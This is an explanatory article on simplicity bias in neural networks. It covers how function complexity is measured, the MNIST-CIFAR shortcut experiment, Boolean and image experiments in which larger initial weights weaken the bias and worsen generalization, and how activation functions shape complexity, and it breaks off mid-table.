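# Accuracy losses when neural network training is pushed away from simple solutions

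## What simplicity bias is and why people try to weaken it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network and its training procedure to fit data with low-complexity functions. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the correct answers, or labels, on a set of examples. Many researchers credit simplicity bias for trained networks' accuracy on examples outside that set, while others blame it for some of the networks' best-known failures. Both groups have run experiments that deliberately weaken the bias and measure the effect on accuracy.

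Modern networks usually have far more weights than training examples, and classical statistics predicts that such models will fit the noise in their data and then predict badly. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily overparameterised networks don't do this. Researchers later attached random labels to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. As Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) recount in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, networks memorized the random labels in not much more time than they needed for the real ones. Training can therefore reach, without much difficulty, functions that fit the training data but are useless on other data.

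Many different functions can fit the same training set. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Each of the 128 strings of seven bits has a label of 0 or 1, and a network is trained on 64 of them. A function that gets those 64 right can give either label to each of the other 64, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training set perfectly. Only one of these functions also labels all the remaining strings correctly, and a learner that picked among them at random would do no better on those strings than a coin toss. With ten classes and a thousand test images, there would be 10^1000 such functions. Yet trained networks often predict well, so something must steer them towards a tiny fraction of these functions.

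Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the architecture, the initial weights, the training objective or the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A linear model has a strong inductive bias, so it can learn from few examples, but it predicts new cases correctly only if the target function, the true mapping from inputs to labels, is also linear. Simplicity bias is the form of inductive bias that researchers most often invoke for neural networks. Early accounts traced it to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. Valle Pérez and colleagues found it before any training, in the prior over functions, which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes a given function.

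"Predicting well" can refer to two kinds of accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy, or accuracy on shifted data, is accuracy on examples from a different source, such as photographs taken in another country or with another make of camera. A network can score highly on one and fail on the other, and much of the disagreement about simplicity bias comes from this difference.

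### How to measure the complexity of a function

Function complexity here means how irregular a network's input-output mapping is, and it has little to do with the network's size. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that making a random network wider did not change the complexity of its functions.

The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. No procedure can compute it for every string, so experimenters use stand-ins. For functions on bits the usual choice is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from data compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts off a new piece each time the text stops being a copy of something earlier; the number of pieces, *N*, is small for repetitive strings. *Valle Pérez and colleagues* and Mingard and colleagues both took their version from *Input–output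 maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, which counts the pieces forwards and backwards and scales the average by the length *n* of the string:

C(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

Strings of all zeros or all ones are an exception and get log₂(n).

A function of three bits has eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, and listing its outputs in that order gives a string of eight bits. For example, the function that copies the last input bit has the string 01010101. This string splits into three pieces, 0, 1 and 010101, and its reversal also splits into three, so the formula gives a complexity of 3 × 3 = 9. The function that outputs 1 when exactly one input bit is 1 has the string 01101000. This string splits into five pieces, 0, 1, 10, 100 and 0, and its reversal splits into four. The average is 4.5, so the complexity is 3 × 4.5 = 13.5.

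Other proxies exist for networks that take images or measurements as input, whose outputs are continuous. Teney and colleagues evaluated networks on a regular grid of inputs and decomposed the outputs into waves. Their measure is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by strength, so a slowly varying function scores low and a jagged one high. A year later, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) switched to total variation, which is easier to compute. They drew a straight path between two training inputs, evaluated the network at regular steps along it, and added up the absolute changes in output between consecutive steps. They then averaged these sums over many such paths.

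The same two strings can also be read as a network's outputs at eight evenly spaced points on a path. 01010101 changes at every step, so its total variation is 7, while 01101000 changes four times, for a total variation of 4. Average frequency is also higher for 01010101, at 4 (the highest value that eight points allow) compared with about 2.4 for 01101000. Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore ranks 01010101 as the simpler string and the other two measures rank it as the more complex one, because strict alternation is easy to describe but not at all smooth.

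Clashes like this are uncommon among the functions that networks compute. The frequency and compression measures correlated closely in random networks, and total variation tracked the frequency measure in trained ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures on Boolean functions and found that all of them correlated but differed in which regularities they could detect. They left open which one best captures the regularity of real-world data. Every compression measure also misses some regularities. Lempel-Ziv, for example, detects no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

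Researchers have not settled on a measure of simplicity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that a broadly applicable measure "remains elusive." They propose fitting polynomials to a network's outputs along paths between data points and averaging the polynomials' degrees, weighted by the size of the coefficients. Other researchers use the Jacobian norm, the size of the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. A report that "more complex" networks did worse is hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities increased.

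### The MNIST-CIFAR experiment

The best-known reason for weakening simplicity bias comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Earlier work had mostly treated the bias as a benefit. Shah and colleagues built a set of images in which either an easy cue or a hard cue was enough to predict the label. Each image stacked a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. The set had 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

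Four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) reached 100% accuracy on the task. To find out which half their outputs depended on, the researchers replaced one half at a time with a half drawn at random from the whole collection, which removed that half's information about the label. They then scored how well each network still separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

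| Test images | Score of the four networks |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 |
| Photograph randomized | 1.00 |
| Digit randomized | 0.50 to 0.54 |

The networks had learned to use only the digit, as they did with two other choices of digits and objects. Changing the photographs barely affected even the raw scores behind the classifications, so a zero joined to a truck would get the "car" label with the usual confidence. Yet the photographs were learnable, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on them when no digit was present.

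The digit was also the more accurate cue, at 100% against 95.4%, so its simplicity may not explain the result. Shah and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data that removed this difference. Each example had 50 numbers, and each number alone predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold on one of the numbers separated the classes. On each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four thresholds. Networks of several types again depended only on the one-threshold number, and a wide network did so even with 249 complex features and one simple one.

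The researchers then made the simple number noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and left the complex ones (now with seven bands) perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the noisy number. Their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, although the same kinds of network reached 100% when the noisy number was removed. The loss occurred on ordinary, unshifted test data, and an extensive search over training settings did not eliminate it. The data were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjectured that the pattern holds more widely.

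The digit does no harm as long as the test images are built the same way as the training images. If a later batch pairs digits and vehicles at random, the digit becomes a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not after the data shift. Natural photographs contain such cues too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example in which a classifier has to tell water birds from land birds. The classifier can rely mostly on the water in the background, but this cue fails when a water bird is photographed on land.

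### Reasons to weaken the bias

Shah and colleagues hypothesized that spurious features are generally simple. If so, a learner with a weaker preference for simplicity would be more likely to learn the features that remain predictive when the data distribution shifts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* makes a more general argument. Evolution took millions of years to solve vision and similar problems, and engineers have worked on them for decades, so a trivial solution that appears to work probably relies on a quirk of the training data. A learner should therefore avoid simple solutions on hard problems, although favouring them is still sensible in general.

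This argument's weak point is its assumption that the spurious cue is the simple one. Marty and colleagues worked out when that assumption holds. They treated learning as compression, in which the best model minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and correct its predictions on the training labels. The description has a fixed length, whereas the corrections grow with the number of examples. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and a reliable rule takes 6,000, but the reliable rule needs half a bit less correction per example. The shortcut has the smaller total below 10,000 examples, and the reliable rule does above that. In this case, either more data or a weaker preference for simplicity would fix the reliance on the shortcut.

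But some unreliable cues are complicated. A model might learn to recognize where each picture was taken from many small background details, and adjust its answers accordingly. Such a model predicts the training data better than the reliable rule does, but it takes more bits to describe and can fail in a new place. Here the preference for simplicity keeps the learner on the reliable rule, and weakening it would do damage. Marty and colleagues call the bias a "double-edged sword", which seems right, because whether it helps on shifted data depends on how the reliable and unreliable cues compare in complexity, and nobody can determine that from the training accuracy.

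*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) still lists simplicity bias among the obstacles to accuracy on shifted data. Training several networks and pooling their answers is not enough on its own. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the pooled networks all ignored the complex features, so some methods force the models to differ.

Another reason to weaken simplicity bias, besides avoiding shortcuts, is that some target functions are irregular. In a table of business records, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can go with an abrupt change in the answer. Teney, Jiang and colleagues suspected that a preference for smooth functions makes networks perform worse on this kind of data.

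Researchers also weaken simplicity bias to test whether it explains why networks predict well. For years, the evidence for this explanation was that networks have the bias and also predict well. Mingard and colleagues point out that as long as nobody could change the bias by much, some other property of the networks might have been responsible. Complexity-raising interventions, which are deliberate changes to the architecture, initial weights, loss or ensemble that make the learned function more complex, let researchers vary the bias and measure the effect on predictions.

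### No bias suits every target

The counting argument about the seven-bit strings limits what such an experiment can show. For any training set, half of the possible labelings of the remaining inputs assign 0 to a given input and half assign 1, so whatever a learner predicts is right half the time. This is the core of the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it for two-class problems as the result that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples over all problems. A network with a strong simplicity bias therefore does no better on this average than a network with a weak one or a random guesser. A related theorem shows, without averaging, that for every learner there is some task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly.

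The averaging gives every labeling the same weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this as the problem with the result, because it means the training data provide no evidence about the remaining labels. Fewer than one bit string in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than itself, so nearly all the labelings in the average have no pattern to learn. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues showed that trained networks could compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and of many tabular data sets far below their raw size, which is practically impossible for random labels. They also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images, and found that networks designed for vision could learn from them. They argue that real problems share a low-complexity structure, so one learner with a general preference for simplicity can handle a wide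 range of them.

This is a good argument for simplicity as a default, but it is about problems in general. Teney, Jiang and colleagues note that a preference that is good on average need not be the best one for a particular data set. Shah and colleagues' noisy artificial data had a pattern that networks could learn perfectly, but simplicity bias still lowered accuracy by about five points. When an intervention raises complexity and accuracy falls, the result is evidence about the tasks in that experiment, whose target functions may have been closer to what the unmodified network tends to learn.

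## Boolean functions: larger initial weights and worse generalization

Mingard and colleagues weakened simplicity bias in networks that learn functions of seven bits by increasing the spread of the random initial weights. The networks still fitted all their training examples, but they learned more complex functions, and they made more errors on new inputs when the target function was simple.

The study built on an earlier experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues. Their network took seven bits as input, passed them through two layers of 40 neurons each, and gave one bit as output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The researchers drew random weights up to 10 billion times, without any training, and counted how often the network computed each function. They then ranked the functions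 from most to least common. The probability of the function at rank *r* was close to

P = 1 / (88.7 × r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128, the number of functions of seven bits. By this formula, the most common function comes up in about 1.1% of draws. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39.

The most common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. This agreed with an upper limit that earlier theory had derived for a wide class of mappings:

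P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the mapping but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the limit. After training, the same kind of network predicted well on simple targets and badly on complex ones, as expected if the bias were responsible. But Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the prior hardly changed when they drew the weights from other distributions, so they had no network with a clearly weaker bias for comparison.

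### How larger weights make a tanh network chaotic

The weights mattered so little because of the activation function. Valle Pérez and colleagues used ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose someone multiplies every weight in a ReLU network by eight. The signals in each layer grow by a positive factor, and so does the final output. The label is 1 if the final output is positive and 0 otherwise, so it stays the same. (The constants that each neuron adds make this only approximately true.)

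Mingard and colleagues used tanh instead, an S-shaped function that is almost straight near zero and flattens out as its output approaches −1 or 1. A tanh neuron with a single input and a weight of 1 turns inputs of −0.1 and 0.1 into outputs of about −0.1 and 0.1. With a weight of 8, the outputs are about −0.66 and 0.66, and a second neuron with the same weight turns these into almost exactly −1 and 1. Large weights can therefore turn a small difference between two inputs into a large one, and the effect builds up from layer to layer.

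In an ordered network, the signals from different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, while in a chaotic network even very similar inputs end up with quite different signals. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study, analyzed the extreme case of a tanh network with infinite width, infinite depth and infinitely large weights. Its outputs for different inputs are uncorrelated, and each is as likely to be positive as negative, so the labels are like a series of coin tosses. Every function of seven bits therefore has the same probability, 2^-128, and no simplicity bias remains.

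The experiments stopped well short of this. The main networks had ten hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 40 neurons each, which is enough to express every function of seven bits. The researchers drew the initial weights from a bell curve centred on zero and varied its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior was almost the same as that of a ReLU network, and the bias weakened as σ_w increased. An infinitely deep tanh network becomes chaotic at σ_w = 1. With ten layers the transition is more gradual, and the researchers explain in the *Peer Review File*, which the journal published with the article, that the prior only began to change appreciably at about 1.5. Few people would choose a setting like σ_w = 8 in practice, but it gives a network that can express the same functions and has a different prior.

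### Errors on simple and complex targets

Mingard and colleagues mainly compared a standard network (σ_w = 1) with a chaotic one (σ_w = 8). For each target function, they trained 1,000 networks of each kind, starting from different random weights. Each network trained on 64 randomly chosen inputs out of the 128 and stopped as soon as it got all 64 right. They then counted its errors on the other 64. They also included an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the functions that fit the training data.

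On simple targets, the standard network made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. The gap shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. The unbiased learner stayed at chance level throughout.

The standard network's most common solution was usually simpler than the target function, while the chaotic network typically found one more complex than the target. Both kinds of solution fit the 64 training examples perfectly, so training accuracy does not distinguish them. The researchers also tested intermediate settings by varying both depth and σ_w, and networks further into the chaotic regime had a weaker bias and made more errors.

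The way the targets were generated could have exaggerated the effect. To vary the complexity, Mingard and colleagues took strings with a chosen number of 1s and shuffled them. Shuffled strings are only simple if they consist almost entirely of one digit, so most of the simple targets gave nearly every input the same label. A network can do well on such a target by giving the common label almost everywhere. The researchers noted this skew, and in some further experiments they instead made targets by repeating a short random string until it filled the whole list of outputs. These targets are simple but can have equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The difference between simple and complex targets was still clear.

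Some simple functions were hard for the standard network too. In a smaller system with five input bits, one target gave the label 1 whenever the last two bits were equal. Its string is 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 100 million random draws of the weights, and the network had trouble learning it. Parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd, was also difficult, and the network could do worse than chance on it. Parity has a short description, but changing any single bit changes the answer. So low Lempel-Ziv complexity is only a rough guide to what these networks learn easily.

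### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

The chaotic network did poorly even though it still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimated that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The number of functions at each level of complexity explains the poor results.

A description that is *K* bits long can take 2^K different forms, so there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity *K*. Suppose that the prior gives each of them a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), where *a* is the strength of the bias. The total weight of all functions at that level is then

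2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

If *a* is 1, the exponent is zero and every complexity level has the same total, so a random draw of the weights is as likely to give a function of complexity 50 as one of complexity 100. If *a* is 0.8, the total is 2^(0.2K), which is 2^10 at level 50 and 2^20 at level 100. A random draw is then 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely to give a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 50. The table compares the two levels for three values of *a*.

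| Strength of bias (a) | One function at level 50, compared with one at level 100 | All functions at level 100, compared with all at level 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^50 times as probable | Equally probable |
| 0.8 | 2^40 times as probable | 2^10 times as probable |
| 0 | Equally probable | 2^50 times as probable |

With *a* = 0.8, a given simple function is still about a trillion times as probable as a given complex one, but there are so many complex functions that the outcome is more likely to be one of them. The training examples rule out most functions at every level of complexity, but among those that fit, the complex ones still have most of the probability. Most of these complex functions disagree with the target on other inputs, so the network tends to overfit.

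The same arithmetic indicates how weak the chaotic network's bias was. The average function has a probability of 3 × 10^-39, so a function 10^25 times as probable comes up about once in 30 trillion draws. In the standard network, whose prior closely followed the ranking formula above, the most common function comes up about once in 90 draws. A factor of 10^25 is about 2^83, which corresponds to an *a* of roughly 0.65 if spread evenly over the 128 bits between the simplest and the most complex functions.

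Direct measurements agreed with the argument. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times for each network and recorded the complexity of the resulting functions. The distribution was nearly flat for the standard network, as expected for *a* = 1, while the chaotic network mostly produced complex functions. The match with *a* = 1 is approximate because Lempel-Ziv complexity does not count bits exactly and stretches the upper end of the scale. They also found the contrast between the two networks when they measured complexity by the balance of 0s and 1s or by the length of the shortest logical formula they could find.

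A bias with *a* above 1 would cause the opposite problem. Simple functions would dominate so heavily that a network would rarely find a complex one, even when the target was complex. The researchers could not test this, because they found no way to make the bias much stronger. When they tried values of σ_w well below 1, the results were broadly the same as for the standard network.

### Predicting what training finds

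The counting argument is about networks with random weights, and it only explains the errors of trained networks if training preserves the prior's preferences. Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out what should happen in that case:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

P(f|S) is the probability of ending up with the function *f* given the training set *S*. P(S|f) is 1 if *f* gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. The rule removes the functions that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the others as they were before training.

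Strictly, this describes a very slow kind of training that repeatedly draws random weights until the network fits the data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this takes 1/P(S) draws on average, which may be only a few when the target is simple. Actual training adjusts the weights step by step and could favour quite different functions. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared the two procedures on several kinds of network and data, and found that they chose functions with roughly similar probabilities.

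For the seven-bit system, Mingard and colleagues made a prediction and checked it. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits *m* randomly drawn examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For instance, a function with 10% errors has about a 3% chance of fitting 32 independent examples and about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64. The researchers grouped functions by complexity and estimated

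P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

where P(K) is the total prior weight of level *K*. They estimated the second factor from the five most accurate functions at that level, since functions with many errors almost never fit the data. This is a crude shortcut, but using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

In the formula, P(K) depends only on the network, and the second factor depends only on the target and the number of examples. Their product closely matched the complexities of the functions that 1,000 trained networks learned, for both the standard and the chaotic network and across several targets and training-set sizes. The training algorithm seems to explain little beyond this, at least in this system. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines more generally whether a simplicity bias in the initial weights is still visible after training. The bias was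 clearly visible in these Boolean networks, because the standard and chaotic networks learned functions of very different complexity from the same kind of data.

The formula also shows how more data can make up for a poor prior. As *m* grows, the second factor peaks more sharply around the target's complexity and eventually outweighs P(K). Consistent with this, Mingard and colleagues found that increasing the training set from 32 to 100 examples helped networks with σ_w of 4 or 8 more than it helped the standard one.

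P(S) can also be used to limit the expected error. Leaving out a correction that is important for small training sets, the limit is

ε ≤ ln(1/P(S)) / m

If random weights fit 64 examples once in a million draws, the expected error is at most about 22%. For the unbiased learner, the probability P(S) of fitting them is 2^-64, and the resulting limit of 69% guarantees nothing. A prior that makes the training data more likely therefore gives a better guarantee, regardless of why it matches the data.

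### A learner with a complexity ceiling

The classical remedy for overfitting is to forbid complex solutions. Mingard and colleagues built a learner that does this by discarding every function whose complexity exceeds a ceiling, and they varied the ceiling. The training set in this experiment had 100 of the 128 inputs, which left 28 test inputs. About 270 million functions (2^28) fit the training set, few enough for a computer to check every one. For the two kinds of network, the researchers trained 5,000 copies until they fitted the training set and rejected those that had learned a function above the ceiling.

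When the ceiling was below the complexity of the target, the learners usually could not fit the training examples at all. The error on new inputs was lowest when the ceiling was exactly at the target's complexity. What happened above that point depended on the bias:

- The unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to the ceiling, because each increase let in many more wrong functions that fit the data.
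- The standard network's error hardly changed. It rarely learned complex functions anyway, so allowing them made little difference.
- The chaotic network had too weak a bias to keep the complex functions out, and its error could be as large as the unbiased learner's.

In 10,000 samples, the chaotic network learned only functions with a complexity above about 70, and the standard network learned only functions below that.

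A standard result from learning theory explains the straight line for the unbiased learner. If a learner chooses among *N* functions and finds one that fits *m* examples, then with 95% confidence its error is at most about (ln N + 3)/m. A complexity ceiling of *K* leaves about 2^K functions, so ln N is about 0.69 × K. With 100 examples, the limit is 17% for a ceiling of 20 and 45% for a ceiling of 60. The limit depends only on the number of functions, so, as Mingard and colleagues point out, an equally short list of very complex functions would give the same guarantee if one of them fitted the data. A complexity ceiling helps because it is a natural way to shorten the list and the target in these tests was simple enough to be on it.

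### Handwritten digits and photographs

Mingard and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in image classification. They used fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, with 2 to 10 hidden layers of 200 neurons, again with tanh. They trained the networks on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs until the networks classified every training image correctly. On both datasets, accuracy on new images fell as the researchers increased σ_w or added layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime.

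There are too many possible functions on images of this size to list, so the researchers used another measure of complexity, the critical sample ratio, which is the share of images that have a differently labelled point close by. Functions with many boundaries between classes have a high ratio. Before training, networks with larger σ_w were much more likely to compute high-ratio functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found, with a four-layer convolutional network (a type designed for images) and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, that low-ratio functions were the most probable.

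To make the target more complex, Mingard and colleagues randomized 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels. The standard network was much more accurate than the chaotic one when the labels were correct, but its advantage shrank as the share of random labels grew. The seven-bit system showed the same pattern.

The evidence from images is less complete. The system is too large for the Bayesian prediction, so the researchers could only observe that complexity and error rose together. They argue that the bias suits these datasets because the images are simpler than they look. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in only about 15 independent ways, by one estimate they cite. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values and vary in about 35 ways.

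### The objection that the system is too small

In the *Peer Review File*, the journal's reviewers disagreed about how much such experiments can show. One called a ten-layer network with seven input bits "extremely unrealistic" and wrote that nobody uses such a structure in practice. This reviewer also found the image results insufficient to support the general claim and suggested a title that would limit the paper to networks of this size. Another considered the small system a strength because it allows precise control, but asked the researchers to give more prominence to their larger experiments.

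The researchers compared their system to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Physicists use this model to explain how magnetism arises, even though it is far simpler than any real magnet. The researchers' network was small by engineering standards, but 64 training examples still left 2^64 ways to fit the data, and the chaotic version showed that the network could overfit. They had also approximated an infinitely wide network by training only the last layer of a network with 16,384 neurons per layer, and the functions it learned had nearly the same distribution of complexities as the smaller network's.

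They added a test with 128 input bits instead of seven. The standard network predicted well on simple targets but failed on complex ones. Networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalize at all, even on simple targets. The test did not persuade the critical reviewer, but the other two reviewers recommended publication.

The reply answers the concern about size well, since neither wider networks nor longer inputs changed the pattern. It is less convincing about realism, because the image networks were fully connected and learned from at most 5,000 images, whereas practical image classifiers usually have architectures designed for images and learn from far more data. Mingard and colleagues accordingly aim only to explain why networks with so many weights generalize at all, and leave open why some networks do better than others. They also think that much of the recent progress in large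 language models comes from biases that training adds to the initial simplicity bias.

A third reviewer asked how the errors of ReLU networks change with σ_w. This is a useful check because larger weights barely alter the simplicity bias of these networks. The result depended on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. With cross-entropy, the loss used in the main experiments, ReLU networks still predicted well when their initial weights were larger. With squared error they did worse, as tanh networks did. The researchers attribute this to squared error comparing the raw output with a fixed target of −1 or 1, which makes the initial scale of the output matter more. Larger initial weights can therefore reduce accuracy even when the prior hardly changes. But under cross-entropy they reduced accuracy much more in tanh networks than in ReLU networks, where they had little effect.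 This supports the view that the weaker simplicity bias caused the accuracy losses in the main experiment.

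## Changing the activation function or removing the bias altogether

In the Boolean experiments, larger initial weights made tanh networks chaotic but barely changed the simplicity bias of ReLU networks. The strength of the bias therefore depends on the activation function. Teney and colleagues examined this dependence in *Neural Redshift* by measuring the complexity of untrained networks with random weights. Gradient descent plays no part in this measurement, so any bias must come from the architecture.

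ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, while several other designs did not. A network built with no bias towards simple functions fitted its training data perfectly but gave seemingly random answers everywhere else. But on targets with many abrupt changes, some networks with a weaker simplicity bias were more accurate than ReLU networks.

### The complexity of untrained networks

The networks in the main experiments were multilayer perceptrons, which in their basic form consist only of fully connected layers. Teney and colleagues drew every weight at random between −s and s, where

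s = α × √(6 / (n_in + n_out))

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. With α = 1, this is a common recipe for initial weights. In a layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others, it keeps the weights between about −0.22 and 0.22. Setting α to 10 makes all the weights ten times as large.

Each network took two numbers between −1 and 1 as input. The researchers computed its output at 64 × 64 evenly spaced points and displayed the results as a grey-scale picture, in which a simple function looks like soft shading and a complex one like static. They measured the picture's average frequency, its Lempel-Ziv complexity (after rounding the outputs to ten levels), and the average order of the polynomials that reproduce it. The polynomial measure agreed closely with the other two. Drawing the weights from other distributions, such as a bell curve, gave similar results.

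Nearly every ReLU network had low complexity, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. ReLU networks can compute complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which a random draw almost never produces. GELU, Swish and SELU, which closely resemble ReLU, behaved much the same way, though complexity rose slightly in deeper networks or with larger weights.

Tanh, sine and Gaussian activations gave very different results. Complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights, which Teney and colleagues increased up to 50-fold for tanh, 30-fold for Gaussian and 20-fold for sine. (A Gaussian neuron responds most strongly when its summed input is near zero.) Few people would start training with weights that large, but the researchers point out that large signals inside a trained network have the same effect.

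The researchers then added other common components to the networks. The table lists what each one did.

| Component | Effect on complexity | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and its relatives | Lower | Rescaling the weights changes the shape of the function little or not at all |
| Layer normalization | Lower, and no longer dependent on the size of the weights | It resets the signals in each layer to a fixed average and spread |
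| Residual connections | Lower at any depth | They add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the activation functions |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activations with large weights | Higher | Small differences between inputs become large ones |
| Depth | Higher, except in plain ReLU networks | These differences grow from layer to layer |
| Multiplicative gating | Higher, even with ReLU | It multiplies signals by one another |
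| Width | None | The contributions of the neurons in a layer average out |

ReLU-like activations, layer normalization and residual connections are standard in modern networks. They are usually credited with making training numerically stable. Teney and colleagues suggest that they also became popular because they bias networks towards simple functions, which often suit real data. Measurements on untrained networks cannot confirm this, because components that make training easier would have become popular even without that bias.

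The same components had similar effects in a language model. The researchers gave GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, random weights in place of its trained ones. They started it with one random token (a word or piece of a word), let it generate 100 more, and averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences. The sequences were fairly simple and repetitive. Replacing GPT-2's usual GELU activation with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex. Larger signals also raised the complexity. The test used only untrained models, so it does not show how the changes would affect a trained model's accuracy.

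### A network that treats all frequencies alike

A picture on a grid can be described completely as a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with its own strength and position. Teney and colleagues built a network with one hidden layer of sine neurons, each of which produces one such wave. Fixed input weights set the wave's frequency, and training adjusts only its strength and position, known as its Fourier coefficient and phase.

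If the constants are random, fast waves are on average as strong as slow ones. The output then looks like white noise, in which the values at different points of the grid, even neighbouring pixels, are uncorrelated. The infinitely deep chaotic tanh network in the previous section had the same property.

Teney and colleagues trained this network to reproduce a well-known test photograph of a cameraman, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The inputs were a pixel's two coordinates and the output was its brightness. They trained it on a random 40% of the pixels, about 1,640 of the 4,096, and had it predict the rest. It reproduced the training pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked "essentially random", a judgment they based on the resulting picture instead of an error score. They called the network useless for practical purposes, although gradient descent trained it without difficulty.

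Ordinary networks filled in the same photograph quite differently. ReLU networks smoothed out fine details and tended to produce large uniform areas, but still produced sharp edges where the training pixels required them. Tanh, sine and Gaussian networks added high-frequency patterns when their initial weights were large. The ReLU networks' pictures also varied somewhat with the initial weights, which the measurements on untrained networks had not predicted. The researchers attribute this to difficulties in training.

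The Fourier network is strong evidence that a perfect fit and a working training algorithm are not enough for good predictions. It is weaker evidence about how complexity affects accuracy, because it is an extreme case and differs from ordinary networks in other ways, such as its fixed first-layer weights.

The researchers also used the photograph to test where trained networks store complexity. After training, they shuffled the weights within each layer, which kept the weights' sizes but destroyed their arrangement. ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions. The other networks kept part of the complexity they had gained, so some of it lay in the sizes of their weights. As training went on, more weights had become unusually large, and large weights affect the complexity of tanh and sine networks much more than that of ReLU networks. This may be why the bias of ReLU networks persists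 through training, even when it starts from a complex function.

### Adjusting complexity with a prefactor

For more gradual changes, Teney and colleagues used a prefactor, a constant *p* that multiplies the input of each activation function φ:

output = φ(p × (weighted sum of inputs + constant))

Multiplying the activation's input by a prefactor of 8 gives the same function as making all the weights and constants that feed into it eight times as large. But the weights keep their usual size, so a training step of a given size still changes them by the usual proportion. A larger prefactor raises the complexity of untrained tanh, sine and Gaussian networks.

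One experiment used whole numbers. The input was a list of integers from 0 to 15. The label was 1 if dividing their sum by *M* left a remainder of at most M/2, and 0 otherwise. With M = 10, a sum of 23 leaves 3 and gets the label 1, and a sum of 28 leaves 8 and gets the label 0. As the sum increases, the label switches twice in every *M* steps:

| M | Label switches per 100 steps | ReLU networks on new inputs |
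|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Succeeded |
| 7 | About 29 | Failed |
| 4 | 50 | Failed |

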